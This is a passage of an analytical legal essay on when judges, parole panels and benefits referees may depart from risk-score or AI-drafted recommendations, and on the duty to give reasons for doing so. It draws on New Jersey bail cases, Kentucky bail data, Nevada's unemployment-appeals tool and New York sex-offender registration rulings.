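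The duty had its first serious test within weeks of the bail law taking effect in January 2017. Prosecutors had charged C.W., who was twenty, with attempting to sexually assault an eleven-year-old girl who lived about a hundred feet away. His PSA scores were 1 out of 6 for the risk of missing court and 2 out of 6 for the risk of new criminal activity, and he had no violence flag. The recommendation was nevertheless against release. The judge released him on home detention with electronic monitoring. When the prosecution sought to appeal, the appeal court told the judge to supply the missing written explanation. Two days later the judge sent a statement that mentioned the low scores again but not the recommendation.

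In *State of New Jersey v. C.W.* (2017), the New Jersey Appellate Division chose to review such decisions for abuse of discretion, partly because trial judges would hear these cases constantly and become expert in them. It would review legal errors without deference, however, and it counted a failure to give adequate reasons as one of those errors. Judges therefore have a practical motive to explain a departure well, because they may lose the appellate court's deference if they don't.

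One section of the statute lists the recommendation among the things a judge "may" take into account, while another says the judge "shall consider" it. The New Jersey Appellate Division read the two together and concluded that a judge may not ignore the recommendation but need not follow it. It also rejected the idea that a recommendation to detain creates a presumption that the defendant must overcome. A judge who departs from the recommendation must still explain why.

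The prosecution wanted the appeal judges to order C.W.'s detention, and the defence wanted them to uphold his release. They instead sent the case back for the trial judge to reconsider and left the release conditions in force. They were sympathetic about the missing explanation, because the trial judge may not have known what the report recommended. The report had read "Release Not Recommended", followed by the conditions to impose "If Released", and the trial judge may have taken these for two equally good options. The court administration had already dropped this format by the time of the ruling.

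In June 2017 the New Jersey Supreme Court dealt with a similar omission in a very short order, *State v. Baker* (2017). The trial judge had given no written reasons for departing from a recommendation to detain, so the court sent the case back for them and kept control of the appeal in the meantime. Baker's judge only had to explain the decision already made, rather than reconsider it as C.W.'s judge did. That is quicker and suits a judge who had good reasons and forgot to record them, but it also allows a judge who had none to invent some. The New York parole board's offer to amend its decision about Susan Cobaugh raised the same worry.

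The judge in Jonathan Mercedes's case gave many reasons for releasing him, so the New Jersey Supreme Court could examine each one in 2018. The court started from the principle that recommendations do not replace judicial discretion. According to the clerk's summary of the ruling, it found fault with much of the judge's reasoning, apart from the point about the pending charge. The judge had treated two drug convictions as one because Mercedes was sentenced for both on the same day, given little weight to nine missed court dates, and doubted an informant's reliability, which courts normally leave to a later stage.

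The justices could not tell how much these mistakes had affected the decision to release Mercedes, so they sent the case back. When a judge lists several reasons, one bad reason can cause a decision to be sent back even if another reason would have supported it. It would help if judges stated which of their reasons would have been enough alone.

### What makes a reason adequate

The judge in C.W.'s case had given some reasons, including C.W.'s ties to the area, his job prospects and his low PSA scores. The scores were the weakest of these reasons because the PSA ignores juvenile records. It therefore did not count the attempted sexual assault C.W. committed as a boy, his two later probation violations, or the three years of confinement a family court then ordered. It also did not count his placement in the highest of the state's three risk tiers for sex offenders. His clean record of court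 attendance also meant less than it seemed to, because he had little chance to miss court while he was confined.

In the notation used earlier, the score *s* = *f*(*X*) estimates the probability of a new offence given the recorded facts *X*. If *Z* is a fact outside *X*, such as a juvenile record, the judge needs P(offence | *X*, *Z*), which may be much higher than P(offence | *X*). A judge who relies on a low score therefore has to address any important *Z* in the file. Besides juvenile records, the PSA leaves out the strength of the prosecution's case, convictions in other states, gang involvement, drug dependence and mental illness.

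The trial judge mentioned the juvenile record in court but, according to the appeal judges, did not explain why it made no difference. They objected more generally to rulings that list the evidence and then announce a result, because such rulings don't show how the judge got from one to the other. On this view, a judge's reasons are adequate only if the judge answers the strongest point on the other side.

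The judge had also said that the prosecution hadn't met its burden of proof. This is a valid legal ground for release, and it is hard to explain why one is *not* persuaded of something, but a judge can say which evidence fell short. C.W.'s judge might have written that the juvenile offence was more than seven years old, that nobody had shown what the probation violations involved, and that electronic monitoring would reveal any attempt to leave the house. An appeal court might disagree, given that the girl lived a hundred feet away, but it would have specific reasons to review.

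The trial judge would also have needed a more complete file to give better reasons. Neither side told the judge that C.W. had appealed against his risk tier, or that another court had ordered officials to reconsider part of it.

Another problem arises when the recommendation follows automatically from the charge. C.W.'s lawyers argued that the system recommends detention for virtually everyone charged with sexual assault. The appeal judges replied that the statute requires an explanation however the recommendation was produced. The Supreme Court's account in *Mercedes* later showed that the lawyers were right about the system. A judge could answer every such recommendation with the same sentence, that it reflects the charge and adds nothing about the defendant. That sentence would fail the test for stock phrases because it would fit any file with the same charge, but the recommendation would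 fail for the same reason. It seems fair to let a judge answer an automatic recommendation briefly, as long as the judge then explains why this defendant can safely be released.

### Reasons in the courtroom

In *From Bright Plots to Blind Spots*, Rengifo and colleagues (2021) found much less careful practice in New Jersey than these judgments call for. They observed a random sample of 372 hearings in two courts after the reform. Prosecutors asked for a departure from the recommended monitoring in 16 per cent of cases, and judges granted most of these requests, increasing supervision. In 39 per cent of cases the researchers saw at least one sign that the judge had cut the review short. They also recorded whether the judge openly told defendants their scores and conditions. Defendants who never hear their score can't notice that the judge has departed from it or object that the departure wasn't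 explained.

Departures from the PSA were also common in a later study, *Detention or Dissent* (Torres, Vaughn and Williams, 2025), which analysed 330 virtual detention hearings in a single New Jersey courtroom. Judges detained most defendants or put them under the strictest monitoring, including some whom the tool rated as lower risk. Departures were linked to signs of danger, such as the number of alleged offences and whether the defendant was already under monitoring.

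These statistical patterns don't establish why judges departed. If judges depart more often when a defendant faces many charges, they may be worried by the charges themselves or by something else in the file that tends to accompany them. A reviewer can still compare the patterns with the judges' written explanations. The findings come from one courtroom, though, so they may reflect the habits of very few judges.

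### When only departing takes effort

New Jersey judges must explain a departure from the recommendation, but they need not give reasons for releasing a defendant as recommended. In other systems, the difference in effort between departing from a recommendation and following it is much larger.

Nevada's employment department has been introducing a Google tool that drafts decisions in appeals over unemployment benefits. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* attributes a delay in its introduction to disappointing accuracy. The software works from a transcript of the Zoom hearing, compares the case with earlier ones and with the law, and sends a recommended decision to a human referee to check, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide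 Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, officials said in 2024 that a referee who agreed with the draft would sign it. A referee who disagreed would revise it, and the department would then investigate the discrepancy.

Officials hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. If a referee who disagrees has to write the ruling in the old way, disagreeing takes almost three hours longer than agreeing, not counting the investigation. A referee with a long queue of cases would need to be very sure of their view before disagreeing.

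The department has a sensible reason to investigate disagreements, since they are a good place to look for the tool's mistakes. But this catches only the mistakes that a referee noticed, because there is no discrepancy to investigate when the referee signs a bad draft. Also checking a random sample of signed drafts would catch some of the missed mistakes and make disagreement look less like misconduct.

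The Nevada draft also includes reasons, so a referee can issue a fully reasoned decision without thinking the case through. Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, objects to this in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025). He draws on *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a minister who had to consider objections to a development on land that Aboriginal women held sacred. The minister relied on a summary of the objections. The judges held that he had to apply his own mind to what the objectors had said and could not adopt somebody else's view of it.

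Pasquale also argues that generative AI only predicts the next word and so cannot do what a human clerk does when drafting for a judge. The legal argument is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how well the software reasons. The law gave the decision to the referee, and even an excellent draft is not the referee's decision if the referee hasn't thought about it. An appeal may not fix the problem. Pasquale cites experts who warn that Nevada's courts cannot substitute their own judgement for the referee's, which could leave a claimant stuck with a mistake that no human considered.

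The campaign group Privacy International has made a similar complaint about IPIC, a tool the British Home Office uses to recommend which immigration cases officials should act on and how. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. These findings come from documents the group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests.

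The evidence for this is fairly good, though it comes from fewer sources than the coverage suggests. EIN, a British immigration law information service, gives the same account and adds that officials who reject a recommendation must tick boxes as well as write an explanation. But EIN isn't independent confirmation, because it credits the *Guardian*, which was reporting on documents that Privacy International had obtained. When Privacy International complained to the regulator, it quoted representatives of affected migrants who say that officials sometimes accept recommendations without recording any reasons, as one would expect if the form doesn't ask for any.

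The Home Office told the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, that IPIC only makes recommendations, that staff can accept or reject them, and that staff have no targets for either. Even if all of this is true, rejecting a recommendation is still more work than accepting it. This imbalance matters more here than in New York, where the extra work falls on a panel that wants to keep someone in prison. Privacy International found references to bail conditions and deportation in the training materials. If IPIC recommends action against a migrant, an official who wants to leave that person alone has to give written reasons.

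### How a recommendation changes behaviour

Kentucky's experience shows that a recommendation can change judges' decisions even when it adds no new information. In 2011 court officers there scored defendants from 0 to 24 on a checklist and told the judge by phone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. Starting that June, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, meaning a score of 13 or less. The checklist stayed the same. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

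Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 of these bail decisions. Before the law, judges set no money bail for 31 per cent of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Afterwards, that share rose by 15 percentage points relative to the share for high-risk defendants, who had no recommendation in either period.

Some of that rise could still have come from the risk level rather than the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the level, which some had previously ignored. To separate the two effects, Albright compared defendants just either side of the line between moderate and high risk. Being on the moderate side raised the chance of release without money bail by 6.5 percentage points before the law and by 12.7 points after it. The recommendation itself could have added at most the difference, 6.2 points.

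Albright then estimated how often judges had been ignoring the risk level. At the line between low and moderate risk, the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Defendants just on the low side were 7.9 points more likely to receive a lenient decision before the law and 9.9 points more likely after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80 per cent of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9). Allowing for the other 20 per cent lowers the estimate of the recommendation's effect, but to no less than 4.6 points. Just above the high-risk line, 16 per cent of defendants were released without money bail, so the recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions in borderline cases by roughly 30 to 40 per cent.

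The same thing happened in the easiest cases. Among people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, the share of lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent. The judges can hardly have needed a label to see that these defendants were low risk.

Albright thinks the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point to the legislature's advice. This is plausible, but the law introduced the recommendation and the duty to explain overriding it at the same time, so the study can't show how much each contributed. To find out, researchers would have to give two groups of judges the same recommendation and make only one group explain its departures.

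Whatever the mechanism, the duty left judges with plenty of freedom, since they could satisfy it by saying "flight risk". Even after a rise of 15 points from 31 per cent, they still went against the recommendation in about half of the cases it covered.

### When a private cost distorts the decision

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, analysed decisions in which departing from a recommendation carries a private loss. In their model, a judge can either detain a defendant (the safe option) or release them (the risky one). Wrongly detaining a harmless person causes society a loss of *c*₁, and wrongly releasing a dangerous one causes a loss of *c*₂. If *p* is the probability that the defendant is dangerous, the average loss is *p* × *c*₂ from release and (1 − *p*) × *c*₁ from detention. The judge should release anyone for whom *p*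 is at most *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂). If *c*₁ is 1 and *c*₂ is 4, the cutoff is 20 per cent.

Now suppose that the tool recommends detention, and that a judge who releases the defendant anyway will face an extra penalty of 5, such as bad publicity or an audit, if the release goes wrong. The cutoff falls to 1 / (1 + 4 + 5), or 10 per cent. A judge who has learned something reassuring at the hearing, and puts the risk at 15 per cent, will now detain a defendant whom society would be better off releasing. McLaughlin and Spiess show that the penalty may lead judges to disregard so much of what they know privately that giving no recommendation would have been better.

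A duty to write reasons differs a little from a penalty for mistakes, because the judge has to do the writing whether or not the decision turns out well. If writing adds 0.5 to the judge's loss from release, the loss is 0.5 + 4*p* for release and 1 − *p* for detention, and the cutoff is again 10 per cent. The duty and the penalty differ most when the judge is certain. A judge who knows that a defendant is harmless has no reason to fear a penalty for mistakes, but still has to write reasons for release. If the writing adds a loss of more than 1, the judge will detain someone whom he or she knows to be harmless.

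This is a serious objection to burdensome forms, but the model assumes that explaining a departure takes everyone the same effort. A judge with a good reason can usually state it in a minute, while a judge without one must make one up or give in. If the duty is easy for the first judge and hard for the second, it mostly removes bad departures. Kentucky's rule was easy for everyone to meet, while Nevada's plan looks burdensome for everyone, since even an obviously correct referee would face an investigation. A better rule would require something short that is hard to fake, such as the particular fact about this person that the tool missed.

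McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that the personal burden of departing from a recommendation can even be useful when decision-makers' aims differ from the law's. Kentucky's legislature evidently thought that judges were demanding money bail too often, and the recommendation moved judges toward demanding it less. That was an improvement only if the legislature was right about bail.

### Requiring reasons in both directions

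One remedy for a one-sided duty is to require officials to explain why they follow a recommendation as well as why they reject it. A referee who signs a wrong draft harms the claimant as much as one who wrongly rewrites a good draft, and the claimant has the same interest in knowing why. If both choices take equal work, officials no longer have a reason to agree just to save time.

The main objection to also requiring reasons for following a recommendation is the time it would take. New Jersey's courts held 14,016 contested detention hearings in 2017, and ten extra minutes of writing in each would have come to more than 2,300 hours. Much of that writing would probably be worthless, because the natural reason for following a recommendation is that one agrees with it. Officials who have to produce thousands of such explanations will soon use a standard paragraph or have a machine write one.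 They may then do the same for departures, and the original rule would lose its main benefit.

A deliberately one-sided duty may also be justified where one mistake is much worse than the other. New York's rule makes it harder to keep a low-risk prisoner in prison, and a legislature that cares about liberty could reasonably want that. But it could pursue the same aim more directly by requiring reasons for any decision that takes away someone's freedom or income, whatever the tool recommended. Then a prisoner with a high score would also get a proper explanation, and officials would not have to justify every routine grant. Pasquale would not require much explanation for simple, low-stakes decisions, such as those on online applications for a fishing licence.

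Changing when people write down their reasons might achieve more than changing how much they write. McLaughlin and Spiess cite experiments in which people followed an algorithm less closely if they had to record a provisional judgement before seeing its advice. Following it less closely helps only if their own judgement is sound, but the record gives a reviewer evidence of what they thought without the tool. Reed's panel could write down its estimate of his risk, with a sentence or two of reasons, before looking at the score. If the score was much lower than the estimate, the panel would only have to add why it was or wasn't changing its mind.

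## How far a decision may depart, and on what grounds

A parole panel can address Daniel Reed's score, explain in writing why it disagrees, and still depart from it for a bad reason or by too much. New York's parole regulation does little to prevent either, since it requires a reason specific to the prisoner but doesn't limit what that reason may be. The state is much stricter with judges who classify people convicted of sex offences.

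### New York's test for sex offenders

People convicted of sex offences who live in New York must register with the state at one of three levels. Level one generally means registering every year for 20 years, while levels two and three mean registering for life. The state tells the public more about an offender at each higher level. A board of examiners proposes a level using a points scale that covers factors such as the number of victims, earlier crimes and drug use. As Judge Cannataro explains in *People v. Green* (2026), a total of 70 points or fewer indicates level one, and 110 or more indicates level three. A judge then holds a hearing and may choose a different level. Under the scale's guidelines, such departures are expected to be "the exception – not the rule".

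The leading case concerns Neil Gillotti, who was 19 and serving in the US Air Force when colleagues found sexual images and videos of children on his computers. The board gave him 55 points but recommended level two. Prosecutors asked for 60 more points: 30 because the images showed at least three victims, 20 because the children were strangers to him, and 10 because he worked at an amusement park. The trial judge agreed, raising his score to 115 points and placing him at level three, and refused his request for a lower level.

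Judge Abdus-Salaam (2014), in *People v Gillotti*, set out three steps for any departure, whether up or down:

1. Is the circumstance, as a matter of law, "of a kind or to a degree" that the guidelines don't adequately take into account?
2. Has the party who wants the departure proved that the circumstance exists?
3. Weighing everything together, would the indicated level overstate or understate the person's danger and risk of sexual reoffending?

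If either of the first two answers is no, the judge must keep the indicated level. If both are yes, the judge may depart but doesn't have to. The Appellate Division, First Department confirmed in *People v Camacho* that the steps apply even to someone whom the guidelines automatically place at level three. New York judges call that automatic placement an "override", but researchers use the same word for a departure.

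Prosecutors need clear and convincing evidence to raise a defendant's level, while a defendant who wants a lower one need only show that the mitigating facts are more likely than not to be true. Suppose the evidence makes it 60 per cent likely that one man has stopped drinking, and 60 per cent likely that another has threatened a former victim. The judge may lower the first man's level because of his sobriety, but cannot raise the second man's because of the threat.

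Some appeal courts had held both sides to the higher standard to be even-handed. Abdus-Salaam thought this was not entirely unreasonable, but rejected it because the statute sets the higher standard only for the prosecution, and because people have a liberty interest in not being mislabeled. Gillotti's case went back to the lower appeal court, which had used the wrong standard.

The Court of Appeals also accepted that the points for strangers and multiple victims may overstate the risk from quite a few people who possess such images. It kept the points but told judges to think hard about departing in these cases. This corrects the overstatement only case by case, and only for defendants who request a departure. George Fazio, whose appeal the court heard together with Gillotti's, had 45 points before the judge added 30 for multiple victims. He never requested a departure, and he stayed at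 level two.

### A departure that succeeded

Daniel Mikalonis sexually abused a child for three years, starting when the child was 13. The board gave him 80 points, which put him at level two, and he tried to lower that to level one in two ways.

In *People v. Mikalonis* (2026), Mikalonis disputed the 15 points he had received for drug use. Without them, he would have had 65 points and would not have needed a departure. Judge Mackey upheld the points because Mikalonis had used marijuana daily until two days before a probation officer interviewed him for sentencing.

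He also asked for a departure because he had done well in treatment. Under the guidelines, an exceptional response to treatment can justify a lower level, which settled the legal question at the first step. As proof, he produced six monthly evaluations in which his instructor gave him 95 of 96 points and praised him repeatedly. The appeal judges then weighed the whole record, including prosecutors' initial agreement to level one, and lowered his level themselves. By contrast, New York judges who overturn a parole denial send the prisoner back to the Board.

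The outcome depended heavily on the word "exceptional". Edwin Ortiz had also completed treatment, and he had no prison disciplinary record or earlier sex offences. In *People v Ortiz* (2025), the Appellate Division, First Department, held that the scale already accounted for all this and left him at level two. Neither court cited evidence that people who excel in treatment reoffend less than people who merely finish it; both relied on the guidelines for that claim.

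### What the scale has already counted

This rule is meant to prevent double counting. If an earlier conviction added 30 points and moved a man from level one to level two, a judge who raises him to level three because of the same conviction counts it twice. In the earlier notation, the score *s* = *f*(*X*) already reflects the recorded facts *X*. A new reason must come from a fact *Z* outside *X* (a difference of kind) or from some detail of *X* that is lost in computing *f* (a difference of degree).

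Points scales lose a lot of detail because they give everyone in a category the same points. Kenneth Townsend received 65 points after he grabbed a stranger outside Penn Station in 2020. He had two earlier convictions for forcible touching and one for attempted robbery. Any one of the three would have earned him the maximum 30 points for criminal history, so the other two added nothing. He also received 10 points for reoffending within three years at liberty. He reoffended after eight months, but someone who reoffended after almost three years would have received the same 10 points.

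The judge raised Townsend to level two because of this record. The New York Court of Appeals' *Oral Argument Transcript* (2026) records his lawyer's objection that the departure "rested entirely on factors already accounted for" by the scale. All seven judges rejected this objection in the New York Court of Appeals' *People v. Townsend* (2026). The scale covers criminal history, but the points did not reflect how bad Townsend's was.

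The same reasoning should lower the risk level for some defendants. A man whose only earlier conviction is for a misdemeanour sex offence also receives 30 points, though he is at the mild end of the category. If judges raise the level for unusually bad records but never lower it for unusually mild ones, they will overstate the risk of the group as a whole.

On the same day, the court decided the case of Hikeem Green, which is unrelated to Yvette Green's parole case. He had trafficked and raped two women, and he scored 115 points. By his hearing he had spent three and a half years in the community without reoffending and had started a freight business. The scale adds points for an unsuitable home or job but takes none away for a good one, so Green had a zero under that heading. Prosecutors argued that the scale had therefore already counted his job and family. Cannataro, writing for four of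 the seven judges, held that a zero doesn't rule out a departure, because good circumstances may reduce the risk by more than a zero reflects.

Green still lost. The majority read the lower court's ruling as a finding that he had not shown how his work and family would make him less likely to reoffend. This seems to demand more than the second step in *Gillotti*, which concerns whether the circumstances exist. Green had produced documents showing his employment.

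Judge Garcia and two colleagues agreed only with the result. They feared that prisoners would now get lower levels because of a promised job or a relative's letter. They pointed out that an offender can ask for a lower level every year, but prosecutors generally can't ask for a higher one if the job disappears. This is a good reason to demand solid proof and give plans little weight. It's a weaker reason to treat a job as already counted, since Garcia would let judges consider that job once the offender had held it for a while as part of an exemplary life at liberty.

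A judge who wants to raise a level faces the same test. In *People v Washington* (2026), the trial judge chose a higher level than either the board or the prosecutors had recommended. The Appellate Division, First Department, restored level one because the record contained no clear and convincing evidence of an aggravating factor that the guidelines had missed.

General research has had little success as a ground for departing. In *People v Young* (2026), the First Department found the studies that Daniel Young cited "insufficiently connected" to his own risk, and noted that he had called no expert to connect them. This is somewhat unfair, because the points on the scale are general too. Prosecutors don't have to prove that having several victims makes a particular defendant more dangerous before the judge adds 30 points. The best defence of the rule is practical. The legislature told judges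 to apply the guidelines, and if every defendant could contest them with rival studies, judges would have to re-examine the scale at every hearing.

An expert who makes the connection may not help the defendant. David Heffler, who examined Gillotti for the defence, cited a study in which only 4 per cent of people who had viewed child pornography without physically abusing a child went on to do so. But he also found that Gillotti had poor emotional control and an unhealthy sexual interest in children, and concluded that Gillotti still presented a risk.

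Heffler's report, as the court described it, included no estimate of how much these findings raised the risk above 4 per cent. If they were three times as common among people who go on to commit such an offence as among people who don't, the odds would rise from 4 to 96 to 12 to 96, a probability of about 11 per cent. So an expert can be right that someone has several warning signs even though the risk is still fairly low.

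### When a second tool disagrees

In *People v Sheriff* (2025), Swalihou Sheriff asked for a lower registration level based on his COMPAS assessment. The Appellate Division, First Department, refused, noting that corrections staff use that assessment to help them supervise people after release. The scores that must guide New York's parole board may therefore carry little weight when a judge sets the same person's registration level.

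That is less inconsistent than it sounds. The COMPAS scales at issue in the parole cases don't measure the risk of sexual offending separately, which is registration's main concern. A person with a low overall risk of arrest can still have a high risk of sexual offending compared with other people.

The same explanation doesn't work for Static-99, which was built specifically to estimate the risk of sexual reoffending. In *People v Cedeno* (2026), the First Department judges held that the defendant's low scores on Static-99 and COMPAS both had "only limited probative value". They gave no reason of their own, but the judges in an earlier New York State case, *People v Artis*, did. They discounted the 62-year-old defendant's low Static-99 score because it was mainly the result of his age.

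This reasoning is close to circular. The judges also held that Artis had not shown that his age reduced his risk, but a low score that results from age is some evidence that it did. They would have done better to ask whether New York's scale gives age enough weight. When two tools use some of the same facts and reach different results, one of them may be weighting those facts badly. A judge who asks only whether the official scale has already counted a fact won't discover whether it gave that fact the right number of points.

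### The size of the departure

The judge in Stephanie Ridley's case identified aggravating circumstances that the guidelines didn't adequately cover and, on that basis alone, put her at level three. In *People v. Ridley* (2025), the Appellate Division, Fourth Department, reversed the decision and sent the case back for a new one, because the judge had not decided whether prosecutors had proved those circumstances or weighed them against anything in her favour. The judge had also added points that the prosecutors hadn't requested.

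Skipping the weighing matters because a judge considers how far to depart only at that step. A ground may justify a departure of one level but not of two. In *People v. Sandikci*, the board had given the defendant 40 points and recommended a departure to level two, while prosecutors wanted level three. The judge chose level two because prosecutors had not justified the larger departure, and the appeal court agreed. However, the New York State courts have upheld a two-level departure for a defendant with 70 points.

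A score near the bottom of a range is not enough by itself to justify a departure to a lower level, as the First Department held in *People v. Hernandez* (2026). In the same court's *People v. Delacruz* (2026), the judges removed 15 of Elijah Delacruz's 125 points because prosecutors couldn't verify an old youth adjudication. That left him with 110, the lowest total for level three, but the judges refused to put him in a lower level. This is sensible, because letting everyone just above a threshold drop below it would only raise the threshold.

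Federal judges in the United States have much more freedom to choose their grounds for departing, and the size of the departure matters more. The Federal Sentencing Guidelines convert the offence and the defendant's record into a range of months. Congress originally made the range binding unless the judge found a circumstance "of a kind, or to a degree" that the guidelines' drafters had not adequately considered. New York still uses almost the same words for sex offenders. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the federal guidelines advisory.

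Two years later the court had to decide how large a departure could be. Brian Gall had joined a group selling ecstasy while at college and left the group after seven months. He stopped using drugs, graduated and became a carpenter before he was charged. The guidelines recommended 30 to 37 months in prison, and the judge gave him three years' probation. An appeal court called this a 100 per cent reduction and held that only extraordinary circumstances could justify it.

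In *Gall v. United States* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected requiring extraordinary circumstances for a sentence outside the guideline range, and rejected using the percentage of the departure to set how strong its justification must be. Probation is a 100 per cent reduction whether the range is one month or a hundred years, and a 5-month reduction is 50 per cent of a 10-month minimum but 5 per cent of a 100-month minimum. The Court also saw no way to calculate whether a reason such as leaving a conspiracy justifies a reduction of more or less than 30 per cent.

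They did agree that a major departure needs a stronger justification than a minor one. The trial judge must make sure that the reasons are strong enough to support the size of the departure, and the appeal court may take that size into account. But the appeal court reviews the sentence only for abuse of discretion, and it may not presume that a sentence is unreasonable because it falls outside the range. A trial judge who takes the duty seriously will therefore think harder about a large departure, but if a judge doesn't, the sentence still has a fair chance of being upheld on appeal.

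Until 2025 federal judges called a sentence outside the range a "departure" if it rested on a ground listed in the guidelines manual, and a "variance", like Gall's, if it rested on the broader factors in the sentencing statute. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025) explains that judges had relied less and less on the listed grounds for two decades. On 1 November 2025 the Commission removed the step in which judges considered departures. According to The Federal Docket's *2025 U.S. Sentencing Guidelines Go Into Effect*, the old provisions are kept in an appendix for historical reference, except for one about defendants who help investigators, which remains in the manual.

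Under the amendment, judges can still sentence outside the range, but they no longer need to check the Commission's list before doing so. Michigan's parole law does almost the opposite, allowing departures only for eleven listed reasons.

The difference makes some sense because New York's sex-offender scale is mostly a forecast, and counting the same fact twice makes a forecast worse. A federal sentence also has to reflect what the defendant deserves, and two judges can disagree about that even when they agree about every fact the guidelines counted. A rule that limits the grounds for departure will therefore do less good in federal sentencing, and it may stop a judge from giving the real reason for departing.

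Under the Code of Virginia's *Use of discretionary sentencing guidelines*, as it stood in August 2026, judges in almost all felony cases must consider the guidelines, state on the record that they have done so, and file a written explanation for any sentence above or below them. But a later subsection provides that a failure to do any of this "shall not be reviewable on appeal". A Virginia defendant therefore cannot appeal because the judge gave no explanation, although the same omission was enough to send Baker's case back in New Jersey.

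Randy Gholson appealed because his sentence exceeded the guidelines, and the judges in *Gholson v. Commonwealth of Virginia* (Virginia courts, 2022) found his case wholly without merit. The following year, state senator John Edwards proposed requiring judges to give an adequate explanation and allowing appeals when they failed to, but the bill was killed, according to VPAP's *Discretionary sentencing guidelines; written explanation, appeal* (2023). Judges' explanations are still useful because court clerks send copies to the state's sentencing commission, which can look for patterns across many cases.

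### Rejecting an expert's advice

Courts have long reviewed decisions by officials who rejected another person's advice. In *Universal Camera v. NLRB* (1951), a hearing examiner found that a company had not dismissed an employee for giving testimony. The National Labor Relations Board, which employed the examiner, reached the opposite conclusion. The US Supreme Court held that the Board was free to disagree, but that a reviewing court had to treat the examiner's report as part of the evidence. The justices reasoned that the evidence for the Board's conclusion could be weaker when an impartial, experienced examiner who had watched the witnesses had concluded the opposite.

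This approach gives a recommendation a definite effect without making it binding. Reed's twenty-minute interview and vague plans for work might be just enough on their own to support a prediction that he will reoffend, but might not be once a reviewer also considers his score of 2.

English courts have also given weight to having seen the witnesses. The New Law Journal's *Natural justice* (2011) reports a case in which the minister needed a very good reason to depart from a parole panel's findings of fact, because the panel had heard the evidence in person. He could form his own view of the risk, but had to give appropriate respect to the panel's. *R (Kumar) v The Secretary of State for Justice* likewise requires the minister to give the Board's advice appropriate weight.

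Parole panels receive advice from psychologists and probation officers. Mark Wells was serving an indeterminate sentence for robbery when a panel refused to release him in April 2019, according to Casemine's *High Court Clarifies Legal Standards for Parole Board Risk Assessments*. Mr Justice Saini, who heard his challenge, tested the panel's conclusion against the evidence while allowing for the panel's expertise. He also held that the duty to give reasons is heavier when a panel rejects an expert's advice.

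Ryan Halliday's case shows what can go wrong with such reasons. His panel rejected a psychologist's conclusions partly because she hadn't seen some police intelligence about drug dealing, even though the panel itself had decided that this intelligence was unsupported and deserved no weight. Solicitors Journal reports that the judge found this inconsistent and irrational, since not seeing intelligence that deserved no weight could hardly have led the psychologist astray. A panel could easily make the same mistake by discounting a score because it omits an allegation that the panel itself does not believe.

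A newer case concerns the weight of evidence more generally. In October 2026 the High Court quashed a parole panel's refusal to release Siratillah Ford. The panel had refused largely because it thought he had probably been involved in a kidnapping. The main evidence linking him to it was a car registered to his siblings, but a photograph showed a driver with darker skin than his. According to the Administrative Court Blog's *"Considerable Caution" in Approaching Unproven Allegations and Drill Music* (2026), the case matters because several badly supported steps can together make a decision irrational, as can giving too little weight to something relevant.

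*Ford*, as the blog describes it, did not concern an expert's advice, but the ruling could help a prisoner whose panel mentions a low score and then gives it almost no weight. Judges usually let the panel decide how much weight to give the evidence, but a reviewer who follows *Ford* could consider that choice together with the other weak points in the panel's reasoning. According to the blog, though, a panel that openly considers the opposing evidence may still be able to reach the same conclusion rationally.

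### Whether a tool deserves an expert's weight

A lawyer can ask a psychologist whether some new fact would change her opinion, and her answer may reveal that she overlooked it or had a good reason to discount it. C.W.'s judge received PSA scores, which no one can question this way. If the judge had received a psychologist's report instead, the prosecutor could have asked the psychologist about C.W.'s juvenile record.

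In other ways a simple points scale is easier to examine than a person. Anyone can work out that Mikalonis would have been at level one without the 15 points for marijuana. Heffler probably couldn't have said how much Gillotti's past volunteering with children had affected his opinion. If a supplier keeps a tool's formula secret, though, a lawyer can't check the arithmetic or question the tool as they could a psychologist.

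A tool also lacks the advantage that earned the examiner in *Universal Camera* such respect, which was seeing the witnesses in person. Reed's panel met him, but the tool used only his file. A record of how people with similar files behaved supports the score, and a panel can't fairly set that record aside just because nobody can cross-examine it. The person who tested the tool can answer questions about whom the test covered and what it measured.

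It therefore seems reasonable for the weight to depend on why the panel wants to depart. If the panel relies on a specific fact the tool didn't use, it should need less justification than it would for rejecting an expert who had considered that fact and thought it unimportant. If the panel only has a general feeling that the score is too low, being unable to question the tool makes little difference, because the panel has no particular question to ask.

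### Two extra months in Malaysia

In 2020, courts in the Malaysian state of Sabah began testing software that recommends sentences. In one of the first cases, the software recommended ten months in prison for Denis Modili, who had admitted possessing drugs, but the magistrate imposed twelve. A higher court later changed the sentence, reportedly without explaining why.

Two months is a modest departure, and under *Gall* a modest reason would be enough to justify it. Under New York's test for sex offenders, the magistrate would need a reason that the software had not already taken into account, and only someone who knew which facts the software used could check that. Other magistrates could have learned from the appeal whether this departure was too large or made on bad grounds. Without reasons, they can't even tell whether the recommendation had anything to do with the change.

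## Is it unreasonable to depart from a more accurate tool?

A parole panel could explain exactly why it rejected Daniel Reed's score and still be worse than the tool at predicting rearrests. His lawyer's most ambitious argument starts from that difference in accuracy:

1. The tool errs less often than the panel.
2. The panel's decision aims at what the tool predicts.
3. Nothing marks Reed's case as an exception.
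4. Therefore it is unreasonable for the panel to depart from the tool.

The argument also assumes that a reasonable person uses the more reliable of two methods. This assumption is hard to deny for a legislature choosing how parole boards should work, but less obvious for a panel deciding about one man it has just met.

### Do tools err less often than people?

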